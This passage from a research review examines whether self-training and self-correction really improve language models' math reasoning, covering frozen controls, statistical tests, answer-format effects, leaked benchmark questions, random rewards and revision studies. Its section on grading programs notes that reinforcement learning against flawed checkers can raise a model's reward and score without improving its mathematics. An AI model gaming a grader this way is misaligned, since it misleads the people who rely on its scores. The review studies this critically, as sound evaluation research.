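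Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5% for the distilled model and from 65.5% to 70.2% for STaR. Xu and colleagues conclude that distillation was the most effective method. This is probably right, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Short answers tend to belong to easier problems, so a model that runs out of space on hard problems is scored on an easier set. Rerunning the test with a higher length limit would show how large the difference is.

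Small tests can also miss real differences. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. Counts of gains and losses have much less power than average accuracy, because only problems near the boundary between solved and unsolved are likely to change status. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changes and showed a difference between STaR and majority-vote training. The researchers estimate that they needed about 249 changes per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With all 1,163 problems, the difference was no longer clear (p = 0.41).

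A small sample can also produce an apparent effect. When the researchers first used ten prompts to test whether self-training weakened a model's refusal of harmful requests, refusals fell by 10 percentage points. With 50 prompts, three repeated tests of the same majority-vote model gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant on its own, but neither of the others supported it. The tests can rule out a change of more than about 11 points, but not a smaller one that would still matter.

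### A test against many baselines

To avoid thresholds, Xu and colleagues pooled all eleven evaluations of the untrained model on AIME, for 1,408 samples per problem. They then used Fisher's exact test to compare each trained model's 128 samples on each problem with this baseline. The test gives the probability of a result at least this good if training had made no difference.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training made no difference, the chance that both successes would fall among the trained model's 128 samples, out of 1,536 in total, is (128/1,536) × (127/1,535), or 0.7%. For a single success the chance is 128/1,536, or 8.3%, which is too high to count as evidence of improvement.

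If training had changed nothing and each of the 60 problems was tested separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be three false alarms on average. The researchers therefore controlled the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the improvements reported. They ranked the 60 probabilities from smallest to largest, found the largest rank r at which the probability was no greater than r × 5%/60, and counted every problem up to that rank as improved. This keeps the false-discovery rate at or below 5%.

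As a check, the researchers treated each of the eleven untrained evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model. The test detected no improvement in any of them, though this is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 24%. But the results for the training methods also held up under stricter corrections and when the researchers pooled fewer baselines.

### Distillation and self-training on equal terms

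The researchers used this test to compare the methods on AIME. All the methods drew on the same training problems and had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The majority-vote and distilled models each trained on about 250 solutions per round, and STaR trained on 205 to 220. The table shows how many problems the models improved on, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 samples.

| Method | Seed | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
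|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | 0 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | 2 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| STaR | 0 | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | 0 | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | 0 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Distillation | 1 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Distillation | 2 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

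Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, distillation improved between 8 and 11, and self-training improved at most 2. The distilled models also had 36–46% of their answers cut off, which can only have lowered their counts. This is strong evidence that a better teacher's solutions gave the model something its own did not, at least on problems it very rarely solved.

This result is not evidence about problems the model could never solve. Of the ten problems with no successes in 1,408 samples, five improved in at least one distillation run and two in at least one self-training run, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). Xu and colleagues make this distinction, but they also write that no self-training run got more than one of 128 samples right on any of these ten problems. That contradicts the two improvements listed in their results, because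 one correct sample is not enough for the test to report an improvement.

Distillation raised accuracy far more than self-training did, and the researchers tested whether this was just a larger gain on every problem. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each method changed the odds of success on rarely and commonly solved problems. Beyond its overall advantage over STaR, distillation multiplied the odds on rarely solved problems by a further factor of about seven. The same analysis doesn't support their claim that self-training improved the odds on all problems by a common factor, because STaR raised the odds on rarely solved problems about three times as much as on the others. Self-training may therefore find some rare solutions too, but much less often than a teacher does.

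### What self-training loses

On the 1,163 problems near the boundary, untrained copies of the model typically gained ten problems and lost eight. Over the same number of evaluations, fine-tuning with STaR gained 149 and lost 106, and average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.6%. Majority-vote fine-tuning gained 145 and lost 88, and accuracy rose from 55.0% to 59.0%. Noise therefore explains less than a tenth of the losses from fine-tuning. In more than half of those losses, the solve rate fell by more than 23.4 points, the largest change among the untrained copies.

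One of the lost problems asks the model to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. The model answered correctly in 104 of 128 samples before majority-vote training and in only eight afterward. In the solutions that Xu and colleagues print, both versions of the model convert the number correctly to 11000111, but the trained one counts six ones instead of five, a mistake that a vote among its answers would now confirm.

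The researchers chose the problems most likely to change, so these numbers don't show how often a model forgets on ordinary tests. On the 200 MATH problems, STaR lost one problem, majority-vote training lost two, and untrained copies typically lost one.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report larger losses in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked individual problems while three models trained with TTRL, and report that 21.6% degraded and 0.7% were newly learned. The two categories are not symmetrical. By their description, a problem counts as learned if accuracy on it goes from zero to one, but counts as degraded if accuracy merely falls. The result also varied greatly between models. On MATH, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, though Llama's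 overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

Two of the three majority-vote seeds in *Phantom Gains* lost more problems than they gained, and the third had a net gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model loses problems when its votes are often wrong and it could previously solve the problems affected. The second condition fits their results. When they trained on the AIME problems themselves, only 26–30% of the votes were right, but contrary to their prediction, the model lost nothing, because it had only eight solved problems to lose.

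The first condition can't be necessary, because STaR trained only on solutions with correct final answers and still lost more on the 1,163 problems than majority-vote training did. Wrong labels probably make the damage worse, but some of it seems to come from changing the weights at all.

### How far the results reach, and what to report

The experiments cover one model, Qwen3-8B, and about 270 training updates to a low-rank adapter. Training for longer, or training the whole network, might give different results. The claim about rarely solved problems is based on 22 AIME questions, and only ten of them come from the 2026 exams, held after the model's training data ended. The training problems were also much easier than AIME. Methods that generate harder problems as the model improves might do better.

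No reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, nor any independent replication. Strozzi's text-editing experiments and the pass@32 results of Qi and colleagues on logic puzzles suggest the same conclusion, but neither study measured how often an untrained copy would seem to gain or lose the ability to solve a problem.

Frozen controls are needed however those questions are resolved, because the false gains came from a model that had not been trained. Any study that counts gained and lost problems should report the same counts for an untrained copy, with a margin of error, after evaluating it as many times as the trained models. It should base those counts on solve rates from many samples, and test each problem against a pooled baseline instead of treating the first success as a new ability. It should also report the share of answers that hit the token limit beside every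 score. Xu and colleagues also recommend using at least three training seeds, scoring them all on the same problems, and calculating statistical power before the experiment starts.

Most of this is inexpensive. The whole study cost $3,171, including $282 for the additional seeds on the 175 problems. A study with three training methods and one frozen control already has four evaluations of its base model. It took nine evaluations for the false expansion rate to settle to within two percentage points. Running the other five on 60 AIME problems would take 38,400 samples, about 1% of all the samples the researchers drew.

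## Can format, leaked test questions or the choice of model explain the gains?

A frozen control shows how much of a gain is noise, but not what caused the rest. A score can rise by 20 points in every repeat of an experiment because the model has learned to put its final answer in the expected format, because it has memorized the test questions, or because almost any training would have raised that particular model's score.

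### Learning to write the answer down

Song and colleagues saw the effect of format when the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models gained more from their first round of self-training on GSM8K than their own judgments of the answers could explain.

Grading the answers in two ways showed that the cause was the models learning the required answer format. Exact matching accepts an answer only in that format, for example after the phrase "The answer is". Flexible matching also accepts it elsewhere in the text. The two scores differed before training but agreed after one round.

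Suppose a model finds the right number for 60 of 100 questions but writes the required phrase in only 50 of those solutions. It scores 50% with exact matching and 60% with flexible matching. If training teaches it only the phrase, the exact score rises by 10 points and the flexible score stays at 60%. Reporting both scores before and after training therefore shows how much of a gain could come from format.

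The prompt can lower a starting score in the same way. Chat models use a template, fixed text around the user's message that marks where it ends and the reply begins, but a model fresh from pretraining has had little training on it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of 500 MATH problems. It solved 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. The instruction-tuned version's score hardly changed, from 82.2% with the template to 83.6% without it.

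Other researchers' starting scores for the same model on the same problems also vary widely. Zuo and colleagues' TTRL experiment started from 46.7%, while Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% in a standardised evaluation for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Training that lifts the model from 47% to 70% may therefore have taught it only to handle the prompt. TTRL reached 83.4%, which is too high for this to be the only explanation.

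Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards, with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers had understated their models' starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully fair, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples. But if a few examples in the prompt can produce the same gain, the training has added little.

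### When the checker rejects a correct answer

Even a well-formatted answer can fail if the grading program reads it wrongly. While building MATH-Beyond, Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found seven ways in which common checkers go wrong. Three of them are easy to illustrate:

- A problem has two valid answers, 5 and 13. The model gives both, but the checker reads only the first or last marked answer.
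- The model marks 20 as its answer, notices a mistake and marks 25, which is correct. A checker that stops at the first marked answer rejects the solution.
- The model correctly marks 4 as its answer, but the checker looks for the word "Answer:" and doesn't find it.

Reinforcement learning often uses the same kind of checker to assign rewards. A model can then get more reward by marking only one answer, only once, in the expected place. This can raise its test score without improving its mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided some of these checking errors by keeping only problems with whole-number answers, and accounted for the others in their grading. For general use, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that tests whether two expressions are equal instead of comparing their text.

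Mayilvahanan and colleagues also count it as an error when a checker rejects a solution that marks the correct answer, 42, but later also marks 84. But a checker lenient enough to accept any correct marked answer would reward a model for listing guesses. It is safer to ask for one final answer and read a sample of the rejected solutions by hand.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers pretrain models on text from the web, which includes benchmark questions and their solutions. To look for leaks, Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of a question and checked whether they continued it word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

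The table shows how often models, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. LiveMathBench is a collection of newer problems, and the table uses its May 2025 version.

| Model | 500 MATH problems | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 41.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
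| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question. On AMC, it scored 53.0% both with whole questions and with the last fifth of each question removed. This is strong evidence that the older tests were in its training data.

A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a test's questions did not leak. The post-trained version of Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8% of the MATH questions, compared with 32.0% for its base model, but it may just respond differently to fragments. The method would also miss questions the model had seen with different wording.

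Many of the closed-loop results in earlier sections, including most of TTRL's, come from Qwen models on these older tests. Leaked questions probably help closed loops in particular. If a model has partly memorized an answer, that answer is likely to win a majority vote, so the model's self-made labels are unusually accurate and training on them makes it reproduce the answer more reliably. The same loop could do much worse on new problems.

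To test training without leaks, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 operations. The answers often have long decimals. For one expression with five operations, the answer is 8586.00036544592. An all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive, so they used

reward = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 earns almost 1, and an answer of 8580 earns about 0.5.

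They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 samples from the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, performance collapsed.

### Rewards that contain no information

Wu and colleagues tried random rewards because of a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Shao's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with five different rewards and measured how its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems changed from the initial 49.4%.

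| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | A most common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a marked box | 13.8 |

Testing only majority vote would overstate how much the model learned from its own judgement. Majority vote added 27.1 points, but the coin toss added 21.4, which leaves 5.7 for the information in the votes. Majority vote beat wrong labels by only 3.0 points, a gap that chance could explain on 500 problems with one answer each.

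The low starting score matters here too, because most of the gain from random rewards was available without changing any weights. Random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, below the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues measured without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team that tested random rewards, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Training on correct answers brought the model to 78.5%, above all of these results. The set-ups differ, so gaps of a few points mean little.

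The effect was much weaker on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong labels each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model's training data, rewards that didn't use correct labels changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

The effect was also weaker in other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with random, wrong-label or format rewards, and OLMo-2-7B improved clearly only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. They used the original settings, which Zuo and colleagues had chosen mainly on Qwen, so better tuning might help the other families.

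### Why would a coin toss help?

Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although the code was never run and the model had to make up the output. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If the two success rates had not changed, this increase would have raised accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

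Two experiments support this account. When the researchers made the model begin its solutions with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell by 21.6. When they rewarded a marked answer only if the solution contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping, so its earlier gain had not come mainly from format.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of clipping, a rule in the training algorithm GRPO. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value, clipping cancels any update that would push it further away. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average. But a token that starts at 85% can never reach its upper limit of 102%, so clipping cancels only downward pushes. A token that starts at 2% can reach both its limits, 1.6% and 2.4%. Common tokens therefore gradually become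 more likely. Without clipping, random rewards gave no dependable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in their first version, but their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains mainly to leaked questions, because a model that has memorised an answer gives that answer's tokens a high probability, which clipping then raises further. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to memorisation.

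Wu and colleagues are too confident that their arithmetic experiment rules out mathematical strength as the cause, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition problems in more than its novelty. A habit of writing code might help a model set up a competition problem but not divide 94 by 6 without running any code. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which memorized answers can't explain. A more direct test would compare gains on MATH questions that the model can complete from memory with gains on those it can't.

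*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training questions do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but leaked test questions would be enough to inflate the score. It also notes that Qwen's developers acknowledge that the close similarity between MATH's training and validation problems may have caused contamination.

The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) describes a third group of researchers who consider the clipping bias too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the model, partly because they found gains outside the Qwen family. The review considers the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found effects outside Qwen. It trained a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply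 on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the string, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the rewards nor the strings contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have triggered something the models had already learned.

These explanations can all be partly right, so a study of self-improvement needs a placebo (the same training with random rewards), models from several families, and test questions newer than any of those models. Shafayat and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their main experiments, so their gains from majority voting are hard to interpret without a placebo, although the later collapse is not in doubt. Song and colleagues' gaps are less open to these explanations, because they measured them before any training and found them in Llama and Yi models too.

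### Old and new exams under one set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested whether published gains remain when all models run on the same software and hardware, with suitable prompts and enough tokens to finish their answers. They averaged ten runs on each AIME exam and three on Minerva, which has many physics problems. The models in the table have 7 billion parameters. LIMR and Oat-Zero are versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenThinker is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

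| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 34.9% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 7.3% | 34.9% |
| OpenThinker | 30.5% | 26.0% | 37.9% |

Reinforcement learning added 7 to 10 points on the 2024 exam and nothing on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Leaked questions probably contributed, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions from memory and none of the 2025 ones. Distillation added about 18 points on each exam, so the 2025 exam was not too hard to show progress.

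Leaked questions can't explain all of the gains, because both trained models doubled the base model's score on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised questions. The trained models' scores matched that of the instruction-tuned version, which suggests that they had learned to follow instructions and present answers properly, though better reasoning may have helped too.

Further reinforcement learning produced no significant gain in most 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. DeepScaleR was the exception. Its score rose from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. The gains were about the same size on both exams, as expected from a real improvement.

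### Better on the practice set, worse elsewhere

A model can also improve on new questions of the kind it practised while getting worse at others. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on their own solutions to GSM8K questions, using an answer key to remove wrong ones. They then tested the models on GSM8K, mathematics questions from the SAT (a US college admission exam) and MAWPS (a collection of simple word problems).

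| Model | GSM8K (points) | SAT (points) | MAWPS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models memorised their training data instead of learning to reason. As further evidence, they report that training changed the network's middle layers most, although the early and late layers matter more for mathematics. But the change differed by only about a fifth between layers, which is weak evidence of memorisation.

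The losses are less certain than they look. The SAT test apparently has only 32 questions, since all the scores are multiples of 1/32. The drops amount to five to eight questions. Llama-2-7B started at 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

The MAWPS results are stranger, because those problems resemble GSM8K's but are easier. In a related distillation experiment, one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 71.6% on GSM8K but only 24.5% on MAWPS, down from the original model's 90.0%. A model that gets better at harder problems is unlikely to lose the ability to solve easy ones of the same kind. More likely, the format of its answers had changed and the grader no longer recognised them.

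As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose averaging the trained weights with the original ones after each round. In one comparison with Llama-2-7B, ordinary self-training added 16.8 points on GSM8K and lost 21 to 25 points on three other tests. With averaging, the model gained 20.5 points on GSM8K and lost nothing on the others. The losses therefore came from moving too far from the original model, but the model could have lost either reasoning ability or only the expected answer format. Regrading the same outputs with flexible matching would distinguish the two.

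## Can a model correct its own answers without being retrained?

Methods that don't change a model's weights either choose among many answers or revise one. Choosing by majority vote has worked reliably since 2022, but revising without outside help has often made answers worse.

### Choosing among answers and revising one

If a system samples answers until the model's own verifier approves one, the answer it returns is a random draw from the approved answers, so accuracy rises by exactly the generation-verification gap. In the earlier example, where filtering raised accuracy on a question from 40% to 60%, the system would need two samples on average.

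The gap therefore directly predicts how much this kind of self-verification helps. On GSM8K, Song and colleagues found gaps below four points for every model when it scored its own answers in writing. Majority voting added 18 points for PaLM-540B, a different and older model.

Revision follows other arithmetic. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. As Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, points out,

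change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − ps.

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and revision corrects 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones, it gains 6 answers and loses 7, so accuracy falls to 69%. With the same two rates, a model that started at 40% would rise to 48%. If r is the share of wrong answers corrected and s is the share of right answers spoiled, revision helps only when initial accuracy is below r/(r + s), which is two thirds here. A strong model can therefore spoil very few of its right answers before revision lowers its accuracy.

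In Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct corrected 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But 89% of its answers had been right at first, so it made 122 corrections and 159 new errors, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

### Rereading without help

In their 2023 study of self-correction, Huang, Chen and colleagues gave models up to two rounds to revise each answer. In one version, they used the answer key to stop revisions as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide without the key whether to keep its answer. One of the tests, HotpotQA, consists of questions that require combining facts from several articles, and the models had to answer these questions from memory.

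| Model | Test | First answer | Two rounds, own judgement | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

When a model revises only the answers that the key marks wrong, it can't spoil a right one. On multiple-choice questions, it can also raise its score by guessing. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong. A program that made two different guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of those on average and bring the score to 87.9%, almost as high as GPT-3.5 reached by revising. The same guessing would bring GPT-4 to 91%, well above its actual score after revising.

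Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it did change an answer, it more often made a correct answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 62.0% to 36.5% accuracy on the same test. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by at most three points after two rounds of review with any of three prompts, and a drop that small on 200 questions could be due to chance.

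Some earlier gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In a task where a text has to include a given set of concepts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang, Chen and colleagues then stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, which brought the score to 81.8% without revision. Revising those texts lowered the score to 75.1%.

Revision also takes several times the computation of a single answer, so to be worthwhile it should beat other uses of that computation. The researchers tested this for debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. After two rounds and nine answers in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, and a vote among three scored 82.5%. They did not run this comparison for a single model revising its own answer, but for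 these models revision would almost certainly have lost, because it took three to five calls and ended with lower accuracy than the first answer.

### Wider tests of revision

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion with CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven tests covering knowledge and everyday reasoning, mathematics, and programming. Intrinsic methods rely on the model's own judgement, while external methods can also use tools such as web search. The table shows average accuracy over several models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

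| Method | Type | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No correction | 86.5% | 75.1% | 80.8% | 18.6% |
| Chain of thought | No correction | 92.0% | 72.6% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| CoVe (answers its own checking questions) | Intrinsic | 92.2% | 79.3% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Self-Refine (criticises and rewrites) | Intrinsic | 91.7% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion without tools | Intrinsic | 67.6% | 65.0% | 69.5% | 19.3% |
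| Reflexion with tools | External | 89.9% | 81.4% | 88.0% | 26.9% |
| RARR (looks up evidence and edits) | External | 88.9% | 82.8% | 85.5% | 36.8% |

Several of these gains have simpler explanations. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning did as well as any correction method. On GPQA, the plain prompt scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many first answers were probably unusable, and a second attempt may have helped mainly by producing a usable one. The gains on MATH are harder to dismiss, but Tie and colleagues did not compare them with a majority vote over several plain answers. On 150 MATH problems, CoVe used 2.5 times as many tokens as the plain prompt, which is enough to generate two or three plain answers.

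The clearest result is that tools changed Reflexion's score by more than 16 points on three of the four tests in the table. The results for methods that fine-tune a model to correct itself are weak evidence, because Tie and colleagues compared four different fine-tuned models with a single base score.

Zhang tested revision on 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Some of the largest gains look like artefacts of low starting scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for the same model without revision.

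In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), people gained more than language models from revising their own answers. Non-expert annotators and five models answered the same multiple-choice mathematics questions, then saw their answers again and could change them. The annotators' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. For four of the five models, including DeepSeek-R1, revising was no better or worse than answering again from scratch.

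Tao and colleagues argue that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer without outside information. Their human results count against this, because the annotators received no outside information either. People can bring out more of what they already know by thinking longer, but the models in this experiment failed to do so.

### When the feedback is good

A model might fail to revise well because it can't find its mistakes, or because it can't use a correct diagnosis. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the first difficulty by giving models feedback after every wrong answer, with up to ten tries per question. It tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking) on nine tasks that included mathematics, science, factual questions and multiplication.

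The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. In the simplest, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the model saw the correct answer and wrote feedback for itself. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback before the model tried again.

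Better feedback helped a great deal. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by following all the sound feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. For the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved, the researchers attributed 63–100% of the failures, depending on the task, to the model not acting on clear and accurate feedback.

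On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. With four options, a model that never repeats a rejected one will reach the right answer by the fourth try. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried improved the results, but models still fell short of their targets. Neither confidence in the first answer nor familiarity with the subject explained why models resisted the feedback.

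These scores can't fall, because the models retried only questions they had got wrong. The experiment therefore measures how often models correct wrong answers, but not how often they change right answers to wrong ones, which caused much of the drop in scores in the earlier studies.

### Teaching a model to revise

Reasoning models check their work and backtrack within one long answer. Reinforcement learning can produce this behavior without anyone writing examples of it. If solutions in which the model rechecks a step reach the correct answer more often than others, they receive more reward, and training makes rechecking more common.

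An early attempt to train a model directly to revise its answers shows why this is difficult. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on MATH with its first answer and 41.4% after revising it. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful revisions left the revised score at 41.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts didn't teach revision either, because the model could get just as much reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it.

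Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises changes to how the model writes its first, so that the two attempts don't become copies of each other. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. A repair earns α, and spoiling a right answer costs α. The rewards come from an answer key, so the training is oracle-supervised, but the model revises without the key afterwards.

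After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Revision had lowered the score by 11.2 points before training and now raised it by 4.4. Almost all of this change came from a drop in the share of problems that went from right to wrong, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

Revising answers with SCoRe also helped more than sampling extra ones when both methods generated 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote among 32 independent answers added 7.4 points, while sampling 16, revising each once and then voting added 10.5. The benefit for a single question is smaller than it first appears, though, because a model trained on single attempts scored 61.8% with its first answer, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after two attempts.

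### Does checking inside a long answer fix mistakes?

*AhaPro* (2026) and *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) compare the first answer a reasoning model states within its reasoning with its final answer. *AhaPro* uses Chinese picture puzzles, and *Long Listening Thoughts* uses questions about sound, with a model trained to listen again and recheck. The table shows their results alongside results for revision in a separate attempt. Its last column is r/(r + s), the starting accuracy above which revision at the same rates would lower accuracy.

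| Model | Task | Starting accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change (points) | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | MATH, second attempt | 53% | 10% | 30% | −11.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with SCoRe | MATH, second attempt | 60% | 15% | 2% | +4.4 | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | BoolQ, second attempt | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K, second attempt | 80% | 48% | 4% | +6.5 | 92% |
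| Qwen 3.8 Max | Picture puzzles, within one answer | 50% | 23% | 6% | +8.4 | 79% |
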